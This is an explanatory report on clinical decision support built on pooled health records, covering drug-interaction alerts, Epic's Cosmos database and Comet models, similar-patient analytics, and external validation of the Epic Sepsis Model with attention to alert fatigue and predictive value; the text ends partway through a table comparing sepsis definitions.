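# Clinical decision support built on pooled data: how recommendations reach clinicians, and alert fatigue

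## What is clinical decision support, and what are pooled data?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, predictions or advice during care. Most of it works through the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to record care and order drugs, tests and procedures. A doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly may see a warning before the order goes through. A nurse may see a score for a ward patient's risk of deteriorating.

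Any clinical decision support system needs medical knowledge that a computer can process, data about the particular patient, and a mechanism that combines the two, according to *Optimizing Strategies for Clinical Decision Support* (Tcheng, Bakken and colleagues, 2017), a US National Academy of Medicine publication. Electronic health records (EHRs) supply the patient data, and 87 percent of office-based physicians in the United States had adopted an EHR by 2015. The medical knowledge often comes from pooled data, meaning patient records or study results combined from many sites and used to build one rule, model or comparison.

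### From a prescription to a warning

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and a doctor begins to order naproxen for joint pain. Naproxen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). NSAIDs also hinder clotting and can cause stomach ulcers, so the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. This example comes from *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a guide for software developers from HL7, an organisation that publishes standards for exchanging health data.

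The process starts with a trigger, an event in the doctor's work. Conventional systems mostly run when the doctor signs the order. HL7 also proposes an earlier trigger, when the doctor selects a drug but has not yet settled on it.

The EHR then sends the decision-support service a request that identifies the patient, the doctor and the draft order, along with the patient's medication records and diagnoses. Including the records and diagnoses in the request saves time, which matters because HL7's *CDS Hooks*, the general standard for such requests, recommends a reply within about half a second. The service can use only the data it receives, so if the patient buys ibuprofen at a supermarket and nobody records it, the service can't warn the doctor about it.

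The service then applies a rule. The simplest kind compares pairs of drugs and produces a warning for every listed pair. This is the common approach today, and according to HL7 it catches most interactions but produces many irrelevant warnings; clinicians ignore about 90 percent of them. The warfarin rule in the guide takes more of the patient's situation into account:

- If the NSAID is diclofenac applied to the skin or eye, the doctor needs no special precautions. In one study the body absorbed only about 6 percent as much from a gel as from a standard systemic dose.
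- If the patient also takes a drug that protects the stomach, such as omeprazole, the advice is to assess the risk and act if necessary.
- If the patient has no such protection and is over 65, or has had an ulcer or a bleed in the upper gut, the doctor should use the combination only if the benefit outweighs the risk. The same advice applies to unprotected patients who take certain other drugs, such as corticosteroids.

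The patient in the example takes omeprazole, so the middle grade applies.

The message goes back to the EHR as a "card". It has an urgency level (info, warning or critical), a one-sentence summary that names both drugs, and an explanation. It can also contain a suggested action, in this case an order for acetaminophen (paracetamol) in place of the naproxen. The EHR controls how the card looks, so the same rule can produce a window that blocks the screen in one hospital and a line of coloured text in another.

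The doctor can accept the suggestion, ignore the card, dismiss it without giving a reason, or dismiss it with one. Clinicians override an alert when they continue with an action the alert advised against. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies. Among the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding interaction alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Either can be a sound clinical reason, and reviewers class an override as appropriate if they later judge it clinically justified.

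The last step is logging. The EHR can report back which card the doctor saw, whether the doctor accepted or overrode it, when, and why. Under HL7's standard, it doesn't report ignored cards, partly because the doctor may still return to them. An analyst who uses only these reports will therefore miss every ignored warning.

### Forms of output

An alert is a message that the system shows or sends without the clinician requesting it. An interruptive alert must be dismissed or answered before the clinician can continue working. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes such an alert at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where a pop-up window appears when a prescription matches a pair in the hospital's interaction database, and the physician needs a password to proceed. A hard stop is stricter because it blocks the order unless someone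 else approves it or the case meets a set condition, such as a recent kidney test.

Many alerts do not interrupt the clinician's work. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes an add-on to a general practice record system that comments on the patient's current treatment while the doctor continues working. It runs when someone opens the record, enters a laboratory result, changes a medication or updates the list of diagnoses.

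A passive display shows information on the screen or on request without interrupting work. An order set groups the usual orders for one condition, so a doctor admitting a patient with pneumonia can pick tests and antibiotics from a single page. A risk score is a number that expresses how likely an event is. An on-request comparison lets a clinician ask how similar patients fared under different treatments. These categories overlap, since a hospital can put a risk score in a column of the ward list as a passive display or use it to trigger an interruptive alert.

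### Who is involved

Prescribers, mostly doctors, receive the drug warnings and are responsible for the orders. Nurses also receive advice. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, a 2026 study from German nursing homes, describes software that recommends or discourages 78 nursing interventions for mobility and pain. Pharmacists check orders and often maintain the drug rules, as the pharmacy department does at Hokkaido.

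Managers and their technical staff choose which alerts to switch on, so they largely determine the alert burden, which is the number of alerts a clinician receives and the work those alerts cause. Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond properly to alerts less often because there are too many or too many are irrelevant. HL7 advises hospitals to involve practising clinicians in choosing alerts, because technical staff are unlikely to have the clinical knowledge to weigh excessive alerts against missed dangers.

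Patients supply the data and bear the consequences, and they may also limit what the software can use. HL7's guide describes a patient who lets only a mental health provider see a prescription for an antidepressant of a type that can interact with NSAIDs. The guide advises against giving the software access to records that the prescriber isn't allowed to see, unless the hospital has a special procedure for it. Following this advice protects the patient's privacy, but a clinician who prescribes an NSAID without access to the antidepressant record gets no warning about the interaction.

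### Rules, models and how to measure them

The warfarin example is a rule-based system, in which experts wrote the conditions and anyone can trace why a warning appeared. To build a predictive model, developers instead take the records of many past patients and use a statistical procedure to find the combination of measurements that best separates those who had the event in question from those who did not. The model then produces a score or a probability for each new patient. *Beyond the threshold* describes both types with one scheme, in which rules or statistical algorithms turn structured patient data into an output. One model used in hospitals is the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores the risk that an inpatient's condition will worsen. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports on a hospital group that connects it to emergency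 teams.

A model can fail when it is used on patients who differ from those whose records it was built from. Hospitals guard against this with local validation, which means testing the model on their own patients' records. Clinicians can also make errors through automation bias, which means following a system's advice when their own judgement or the evidence should prevail.

The table applies the standard measures to an invented hospital with 1,000 inpatients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

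| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which a model triggers an alert | The hospital chooses 60 out of 100, and 135 patients score higher |
| Sensitivity | The share of patients with the condition whom the system flags | It flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis: 80 percent |
| Specificity | The share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged | It leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged: 90 percent |
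| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of flagged patients who have the condition | Of the 135 flagged patients, 40 have sepsis: 30 percent |
| AUROC | The probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.85, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 85 of 100 random pairs |
| Calibration | How closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 develop sepsis |

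Lowering the threshold flags more of the patients with sepsis and more of those without it. PPV also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7 percent. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model with an excellent AUROC can still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk would make the predictions far too low but leave the AUROC unchanged.

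### Three kinds of pooling

Drug knowledge bases pool published findings. Their editors read trials, case reports and manufacturers' information, then record which drugs interact and how seriously. HL7 reports that most health systems buy a commercial knowledge base and adjust its settings, and the resulting alerts differ widely between institutions. The Belgian hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* uses a commercial database that sorts interactions into eight categories by severity and relevance. Pharmacists in Hokkaido built their own database from the package inserts that Japanese manufacturers must supply.

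Editors have to decide which interactions deserve a warning. For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, researchers reviewed 20 years of literature and presented the results to a panel that included knowledge-base vendors, EHR vendors and public agencies. The panel chose five criteria: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and the strength of the evidence. Data on probability are often lacking. Even for warfarin and NSAIDs, a well-known pair, HL7's guide lists the frequency of harm as "unknown" and adds that such figures are rarely available. A doctor can therefore get a warning from this kind of knowledge base that a combination is dangerous, but not learn how often it causes harm.

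Risk equations pool research cohorts, groups of people whom investigators have followed for years with planned measurements. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published in 2013, are the best-known case. Their developers merged participants' data from several long-running American studies, including the Framingham Heart Study, to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. The calculation has the form

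risk = 1 − S^exp(L − M)

where L is a weighted sum of the patient's risk factors (age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes), M is the average of that sum in the cohort, and S is the share of people with average risk factors who go ten years without an event. The pooled data supply the weights, M and S. The patient's own record supplies the rest.

Combined hospital records pool what clinicians wrote down during ordinary care. These collections are far larger than any cohort, but nobody planned the measurements to answer a research question. Oracle's collection covers more than 100 million patients, according to the 2026 review *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and the main example in this field is larger.

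### Cosmos

Cosmos is a database that Epic Systems, an American EHR company, runs with the health systems that use its software. *The Cosmos Collaborative* (Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues, 2021) reported that it held the records of 60 million patients from 75 sites in August 2020. In 2026, Epic's *Cosmos* home page listed 310 million patients, 2,346 hospitals and 52,400 clinics. Epic's *About Cosmos* page lists 20.4 billion encounters, such as visits, calls and admissions. Researchers use the data for studies, and Epic uses them to build tools for use during care.

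Howat, Martell and colleagues (2026), a team from Epic and participating health systems, give the fullest recent account in *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*. More than 330 organisations contribute, nearly all in the United States, with others in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. They range from academic medical centres to small rural hospitals and community clinics. Joining is voluntary, but Tarabichi and colleagues describe contribution as "all or none", meaning that a health system cannot hold back part of its data or veto particular queries.

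Hospitals record the same fact in different ways, so each contributor must first translate its data into shared codes. One laboratory may label a test "glucose, serum" and another "GLU", and both map it to the same entry in LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests. ICD codes do the same for diagnoses and RxNorm codes for drugs. Epic hides values that match no code. It then checks each organisation's data against set limits before releasing the data to users. For instance, more than 95 percent of hospital admissions must have a discharge time, and fewer than 1 percent may show a stay of over a year. Epic repeats these checks every quarter.

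Epic merges a patient's records from different hospitals so that the patient is counted only once. Its network for exchanging charts already links records of the same person, and contributors send a scrambled version of that link, so Epic can merge the records without the patient's name. In a Los Angeles test that Tarabichi and colleagues cite, the linking made no false matches and missed about 3 percent of true ones. Howat and colleagues report that 39 percent of patients have at least five years of data. Analysts who want individual records work with a version in which Epic has shifted the dates and removed any location finer than the state. Other users see only totals, and the system masks counts of ten or fewer.

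Cosmos is large but incomplete. It contains no clinical notes, images or genome sequences, and it often lacks records of deaths outside hospital and of whether patients took their drugs. All of its data come from customers of one company. Its American patients mostly match the census population on sex and race, but people aged 75 and over make up 13.7 percent of Cosmos and 6.7 percent of the census figures, although Howat and colleagues describe the two populations as similar. Recording habits also vary between hospitals and over time, so an apparent rise in a disease may come from a change in how hospitals bill for it.

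## How do pooled records become advice on a clinician's screen?

To turn old records into advice, someone has to decide which past patients resemble the current one, at what point in their care to compare them, and what counts as a good result. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* (Ng, Kartoun and colleagues, 2021) describes these choices in detail. The team, mostly from IBM Research and the medical group Atrius Health, used the records of about 2.5 million patients of a health care provider in eastern Massachusetts. For each new patient, their software assembles a group of similar cases, which they call a precision cohort, and shows the doctor how those patients fared on different drugs for high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or high cholesterol.

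### Decision points

The system compares visits rather than whole patients. It uses decision points, which are visits at which the patient's condition was out of control, so the doctor had reason to consider changing treatment. For high blood pressure, the decision point is the date of the second of two consecutive readings of at least 140 (systolic) or 90 (diastolic), taken no more than a year apart. Records from 2004 to 2018 yielded 733,300 such points from 157,942 adults, or about 4.6 per patient.

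For each decision point, the software collects the patient's earlier diagnoses, test results and drugs, then records which drugs the doctor started or stopped. The outcome is the first blood pressure reading in the following year, and a reading below 140/90 counts as controlled. If the doctor changed the treatment, the software excludes readings from the first two weeks to give a new drug time to act.

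An EHR contains thousands of variables for judging whether two patients are alike, but most are irrelevant to blood pressure. Clinicians on the team read the treatment guidelines and listed the recommended drugs and the patient characteristics that matter for choosing among them. The team also fitted 200 regression models, each to a random three quarters of the decision points, and kept the variables selected in at least 150 of them. Clinicians then removed variables that duplicated others or made no physiological sense.

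### From 733,000 cases to 15,000

In the paper's hypertension example, the search begins with about 733,000 decision points, though the true number may be nearer 683,000, because 733,000 is also the paper's total before the team set aside 50,000 for training. An exact-match filter then discards every case that differs from the current patient on key characteristics, such as current blood pressure drugs, diabetes, or being 60 or older. About 130,000 cases remain.

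Many of these still differ from the patient in other ways, so the software calculates a distance between the patient and each remaining case:

D(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √[(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ W Wᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ)]

Here xᵢ is a column of numbers describing the current patient, and xⱼ is the same column for a past case. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference on each variable. The symbol ᵀ means "transpose", which turns a column into a row, or flips a table in the same way, so that the whole product is a single number. W is a table of weights. If W Wᵀ had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, D would be ordinary straight-line distance and all variables would count equally. If there were only two variables, with weights of 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal of W, two patients who differed by one unit on the first variable would be 2 apart, and two who differed by one unit on the second would be 0.5 apart.

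The software learns W from the 50,000 training cases. It searches for the weights that best separate neighbouring cases in which blood pressure later came under control from those in which it did not. Variables strongly related to control therefore get large weights. Each disease has its own W, because two patients can be similar in their blood pressure but very different in their diabetes.

The software next ranks the 130,000 cases by distance and keeps those within a set limit. A larger cohort gives steadier percentages but includes patients who are less alike, so those whose doctors changed the treatment may differ from those whose doctors did not. The team measured this imbalance for each variable as the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation in the group whose treatment changed. If the average ages were 68 and 67 and the standard deviation was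 10 years, the imbalance would be 0.1. In the example, a distance limit of 0.7 kept the imbalance below 0.03 and left about 15,000 cases.

Finally, the software groups the cohort by what each doctor did. It calculates the percentage of cases that came under control after each choice and compares it with the percentage after "no change". A chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the difference, with a correction that makes the threshold stricter when there are more options to test. This takes a few seconds of processor time, so a doctor can have the result during the visit.

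### What the doctor sees

The result appears in a frame within the EHR as a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which the thickness of each line represents a quantity, here the number of cases. One diagram in the paper is for a patient over 65 who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. It starts from a black block that represents the whole cohort, and a line leaves the block for each choice doctors made. Each line's label gives the drug, a plus sign for starting it or a minus sign for stopping it, and the percentage of cases later under control.

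The line for "no change" is grey. Green lines above it show choices followed by better control, and red lines below it show choices followed by worse control. Dark shades mark statistically significant differences, and pale shades mark the rest. The lines end in a green block for controlled cases and a red block for uncontrolled ones.

Patients who pass the same filter can still get different diagrams. Ng and colleagues show two patients over 60 on lisinopril. For one, adding either amlodipine or a thiazide diuretic was associated with significantly better blood pressure control. For the other, only adding the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide was.

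The team tried out prototypes with clinicians and reports that doctors in the pilot understood the diagram accurately, but gives no figures.

### How the diagram can mislead

The most serious problem is confounding, where something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors tend to add a second drug for patients who take the first one reliably, but not for those they suspect of skipping tablets. Patients with the added drug will then have better blood pressure control even if the drug does nothing. The bias can also run the other way, if doctors add drugs mainly for patients whose blood pressure is hard to control. Matching removes such differences only when they are recorded, and the pilot used no data on whether patients took their drugs. An imbalance below 0.03 on the recorded variables therefore does not guarantee balance on the others.

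Even without confounding, a doctor can mistake a control rate for a treatment effect. If a chart shows that 60 percent of patients reached control with a new drug (green line) and 48 percent reached it without the drug (grey line), the drug's estimated effect is the gap of 12 points, which confounding may have inflated or shrunk. A doctor could easily conclude instead that the drug works in 60 percent of patients.

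Dark green is less reassuring than it seems. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but in a cohort of 15,000, a difference caused by confounding can also be highly significant. Many patients contributed several cases, but the test treats every case as independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The thickness of a line shows how often doctors made a choice, which may reflect habit more than merit. Doctors left the patient's drugs unchanged at 81 percent of the hypertension decision points, even though the blood pressure was too high. Old records also contain outdated practice. Ng and colleagues limited this problem by including only drugs approved in current guidelines and by choosing study periods to fit recent guidance.

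The data did not include doses, so doubling a patient's lisinopril counts as "no change", the same as doing nothing. If higher doses help, the percentage on the grey "no change" line rises and the other options look less useful by comparison. Advice on diet and exercise also counts as "no change".

Patients with rare diseases have too few similar cases for comparison, and so do unusual patients with common diseases. The hypertension filters divided the decision points into 32,656 groups, 70 percent of which had fewer than five cases. Records from more hospitals would add cases, but Ng and colleagues warn that differences between health systems could introduce new confounders.

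All of this affects estimates of how much good such a system could do. Ng and colleagues found at least one significantly better option than "no change" at 75 percent of the decision points for hypertension, 74 percent for diabetes and 85 percent for high cholesterol. In a companion study, *Precision population analytics*, Tang, Miller and colleagues (2021) projected that if doctors had always picked the option with the best results among similar patients, control would have risen from 48.0 to 65.1 percent for hypertension, from 22.5 to 37.7 percent for diabetes, and from 31.7 to 75.3 percent for high cholesterol. These projections come from old records and hold only if the drugs caused the differences between groups. Picking the best of many options also favours those that did well by luck.

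Ng and colleagues reply that their analysis "does not lead to recommended actions, nor does it replace clinical guidelines", and that doctors must use judgement in applying it. The software does leave the choice to the doctor, but its diagram ranks the options by colouring one dark green and placing it above the rest. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may well treat that ranking as a recommendation. Primary care doctors used the hypertension and diabetes versions during visits in the pilot. The paper reports no effect on their prescribing or their patients' health, and it calls for a prospective evaluation.

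### Stanford's "Green Button" service

Stanford took a slower approach and had people search the data to answer clinicians' questions. *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*, from Stanford's Shah Lab, traces the idea to a 2014 article that proposed a "Green Button" for looking up what happened to similar patients. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) argued for a consultation service staffed by medical and data experts, which would work much like a referral to a specialist. Stanford ran such a service from 2017 to August 2019, and *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes its first 100 requests.

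A doctor emailed a question, and a clinician on the team helped restate it to specify the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and time period. A data specialist searched for matching patients in Stanford's own records of 3.1 million people or in two insurance databases covering 124 million and 53 million. A data scientist ran the analysis, and the team explained its report to the doctor in person. The median request took five days, and the team estimates that each consultation costs about $550. Ng and colleagues' software answers in seconds but covers three diseases, whereas a Stanford doctor could ask about almost anything.

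The team completed 83 of the 100 requests. The other 17 failed for reasons such as missing data or too few patients. In ten cases, the doctor said that the answer would change the treatment of a current or future patient. Fifty-two consultations guided further research, and 27 had no clear consequence. The ten changes to care came mostly from questions about how the hospital managed its patients and what laboratory results meant. None came from the 29 requests about the outcomes of approved drugs, or from the four requests to compare treatments for understudied groups.

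One of the ten concerned procalcitonin, a blood marker that helps to distinguish bacterial from other infections. The team analysed about 16,000 procalcitonin tests and 29,000 blood cultures and found that a result above the hospital's cut-off was not associated with a positive culture. Stanford then stopped using the marker to decide on blood cultures when doctors were considering ending antibiotics. Another case involved a child with mononeuritis multiplex, a rare condition that damages several separate nerves. The team summarised the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age. The summary and further tests pointed to the after-effects of a viral infection, and the child improved on steroids. These cases show how a report can inform a decision, but the child might have received the same treatment without one.

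Unlike Ng and colleagues, Callahan and colleagues also measured how often their treatment comparisons produced false positives. They ran their usual analysis on Stanford's records for pairs of drugs and outcomes that reference lists class as unrelated. For each pair, they matched patients on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with a given history would receive the drug. The analysis found an effect in 27 of 137 pairs from one list and 7 of 42 from another, false positive rates of 20 and 17 percent. Chance alone should produce about 5 percent at the significance level they used. Confounding that remained after matching probably caused much of the excess, and there is no obvious reason to expect less of it in other comparisons of similar patients.

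When the team repeated its comparisons in the insurance databases, 68 percent of the results in one and 74 percent in the other agreed with Stanford's. Callahan and colleagues point out that randomised trials agree with one another at a similar rate, 67 to 87 percent. But two databases can agree because they share a bias, for instance if doctors everywhere reserve a drug for their sickest patients. The service did not measure patients' outcomes, and its users were volunteers who may have been inclined to value it. Its founders have since started a company, Atropos Health, to offer the same kind of service nationally.

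### Best Care Choices and Look-Alikes

Epic's tools apply the similar-patient idea to Cosmos, which covers more than a hundred times as many patients as the records Ng and colleagues used. One of them, Best Care Choices for My Patient, shows a doctor how similar patients responded to the treatments under consideration. Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would begin with hypertension. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports from the company's annual meeting that nearly 60 organisations were using the tool by August 2026.

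Look-Alikes is for very rare conditions and unsolved cases, where even Cosmos may hold too few patients for a useful percentage. According to Epic, it puts the doctor in touch with other doctors in the network who have treated someone with similar symptoms. Unlike a statistical comparison, these colleagues can explain why they chose a treatment and what is missing from the record. Doctors used Look-Alikes 25,000 times in the year to August 2026, or about 11 times per hospital in Cosmos.

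These figures measure use, and no published study appears to have tested whether Best Care Choices changes what doctors prescribe or how their patients fare. Epic gives no outcome figures for Look-Alikes. The size of Cosmos makes the percentages more precise but does not reduce confounding, so a difference calculated from hundreds of millions of patients can have a very small margin of error and still be biased.

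### Recommending what colleagues order

Other tools, called order recommenders, learn from pooled records which tests, drugs and referrals doctors usually order for patients like the current one, much as an online shop suggests what other customers bought. They don't take patients' outcomes into account. *ClinicNet* describes a model that predicts hospital orders from similar past cases. The model's lists predicted doctors' orders more accurately than the checklists that hospital committees write by hand.

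Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, tested a recommender on 34 doctors, who each worked through five simulated emergency cases with the recommender available at random. Doctors spent about 6.7 minutes per case with or without it, but placed an average of 17.1 orders with it and 15.8 without. The recommender's suggestions included 59 percent of relevant orders, compared with 41 percent for manual search results, and 25 percent of the suggestions were relevant, compared with 17 percent of the search results. The doctors liked the tool. Whether the additional orders would have helped real patients is unknown, since they could be unnecessary tests or ones the doctors would otherwise have forgotten.

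The usual way of scoring these systems cannot settle that question. Developers count a suggestion as correct if the doctor in the record placed the same order, so a recommender that reproduces a wasteful habit scores well. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* describes a partial remedy. The algorithm's developers compared its top four suggestions with the orders that children received at their first visit to a hormone specialist, and also asked the specialists at Stanford Children's Health whether the suggestions were clinically appropriate. The specialists' answers can reveal a bad habit in the records, unless the specialists share that habit.

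### Comet and simulated futures

Hospital models for sepsis or deterioration each predict one kind of event, while Epic's Comet models are meant to predict almost any event that appears in a coded record. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from Epic, Microsoft and Yale trained Comet on 115 billion medical events from the records of 118 million Cosmos patients. Comet uses the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but learns to predict the next event in a patient's record instead of the next piece of text.

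The developers first convert each record into a chronological sequence of codes. A code may stand for a diagnosis, a drug order, a range of laboratory values or the passage of some weeks. To make a forecast, Comet takes the patient's sequence up to today and draws the next event at random according to the probabilities it has learned. It adds that event to the sequence and draws another, continuing until the simulated timeline covers, say, two years. It then starts again from today, and the timelines differ because each draw is random.

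The risk estimate is the share of simulated timelines in which an event occurs. If 6 of 60 timelines contain a stroke, the estimated risk is 10 percent. The same timelines can also supply the risk of a hospital stay or the likely number of clinic visits, without a separate model. The estimates are coarse for rare events. With 60 timelines, the smallest risk above zero is 1.7 percent, but each of the new diseases in one of the team's tests occurred in fewer than 1.5 percent of patients. More timelines give finer estimates but take more computing time.

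Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with specialised models, each built for one task, on 78 tasks. Comet matched or beat them on most. For hospital readmission within 30 days, the largest Comet model had an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart disease, stroke and other diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team does not know why. For first diagnoses of six diseases in the general population, Comet had the higher AUROC for only one, but it did better on all six by a measure that gives more weight to whether flagged patients have the disease.

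Comet also flagged many patients, including some with cancer, weeks before their diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues caution that the model may partly be picking up doctors' suspicions. If a doctor has already ordered a scan of the pancreas, the order is in the record and the model can use it to predict pancreatic disease. An early flag is useful to a doctor who has not yet thought of the disease, but the test did not separate those cases from ones where the doctor already suspected it.

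A forecast of this kind is also not enough to guide treatment. Comet learns what tends to follow a drug order in ordinary care. If a doctor added a drug to the record and ran the simulation again, the new timelines would reflect both the drug's effect and the kinds of patients who usually receive it. This is the confounding problem from the hypertension diagram, but it is harder to notice here because there are no comparison groups to inspect. In NEJM AI's *Epic’s Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026), Hain, one of Comet's developers at Epic, discusses the need to understand causes as well as correlations.

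Epic now calls the models Curiosity. Epic's *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights* promises that the models will be evaluated case by case before any use in daily work. Researchers gained access through a virtual laboratory in February 2026, according to TechTarget. By August, Fierce Healthcare reports, 20 health care organisations were validating the models, and Epic planned to build them into its EHR software in March 2027. On that schedule, Curiosity was still being validated at the end of 2026, and no results from routine care were available.

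The early studies use past records. Researchers at Yale applied Curiosity to 3,000 patients whom emergency departments had sent home after treatment for abdominal pain. It was better than a conventional model at predicting which of them would return and need admission. Waxler and colleagues had not checked whether Comet remains accurate and well calibrated within particular groups of patients, so each hospital would still need to validate it locally.

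## Why do models trained on pooled data raise false alarms in a particular hospital?

When a condition is uncommon, even a fairly accurate model flags more patients who don't have it than patients who do. The positive predictive value (PPV), or share of correct flags, follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

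Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Patients without the condition far outnumber those with it, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms and lowers that share.

### The Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using. The model scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

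Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6 percent. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33 percent, its specificity 83 percent, its PPV 12 percent and its AUROC 0.63.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 stays, with prevalence rounded to 7 percent, and then changes the inputs.

| Scenario | True flags | False flags | PPV |
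|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan: prevalence 7%, sensitivity 33%, specificity 83% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| Prevalence falls to 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| Specificity rises to 95% | 23 | 47 | 33% |
| Sensitivity doubles to 66% | 46 | 158 | 23% |
| Prevalence 2% and specificity 95% | 7 | 49 | 12% |

Better specificity raises PPV more than doubling the sensitivity does, because 930 of the 1,000 patients have no sepsis. But a hospital where sepsis is rare could use the far more specific model in the last row and still get about the same PPV as Michigan.

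The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of sepsis after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is about 1.9 for Michigan. A flag there raised the odds from about 1:13 to about 1:7. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) cite a PPV of 60 percent as a level that might balance alert fatigue against better decisions. Reaching that PPV at Michigan's prevalence would take a multiplier of about 20, which would require specificity above 98 percent if sensitivity stayed at 33 percent.

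Clinicians also learned nothing new from many of the correct flags. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38 flagged stays, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget that these 183 were the patients the model was meant to find. The spokesperson also objected that the study left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that it used a threshold low enough to flag many patients. A higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to an Epic statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

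The objection about fine-tuning is fair, and Epic later built local training into the model's second version. The objection about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's own operations committee had chosen to alert at a score of 6, which Kamran and colleagues report was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and would have missed more.

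### Differences that pooling does not remove

Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, none of them Michigan. Pooling that many records makes the weights precise, but they describe the average patient at those three organisations. Another hospital may differ in its patients, record-keeping and routines.

The clearest evidence on patients comes from *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023), which tested the same Epic model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.72, according to hospital-level figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The model did worse where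 sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In the two hospitals where 12 percent of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56.

Under the PPV formula, a smaller share of alerts are false when sepsis is more common, but the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a hospital full of very sick people, many patients without sepsis also have a fast pulse, low blood pressure and failing kidneys, so the model is worse at telling them apart from patients with sepsis. AUROC did not always fall as the sepsis rate rose, however. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5 percent had an AUROC of 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2 percent reached 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to tell which of their differences matters most.

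Coding is another source of error. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to identify the sepsis cases in its training data. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the model partly learned whose charts get a sepsis code. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. An evaluation elsewhere that also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83, in line with Epic's figures.

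Even without billing codes, experts use several definitions of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They used the second version of the Epic model.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
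|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |

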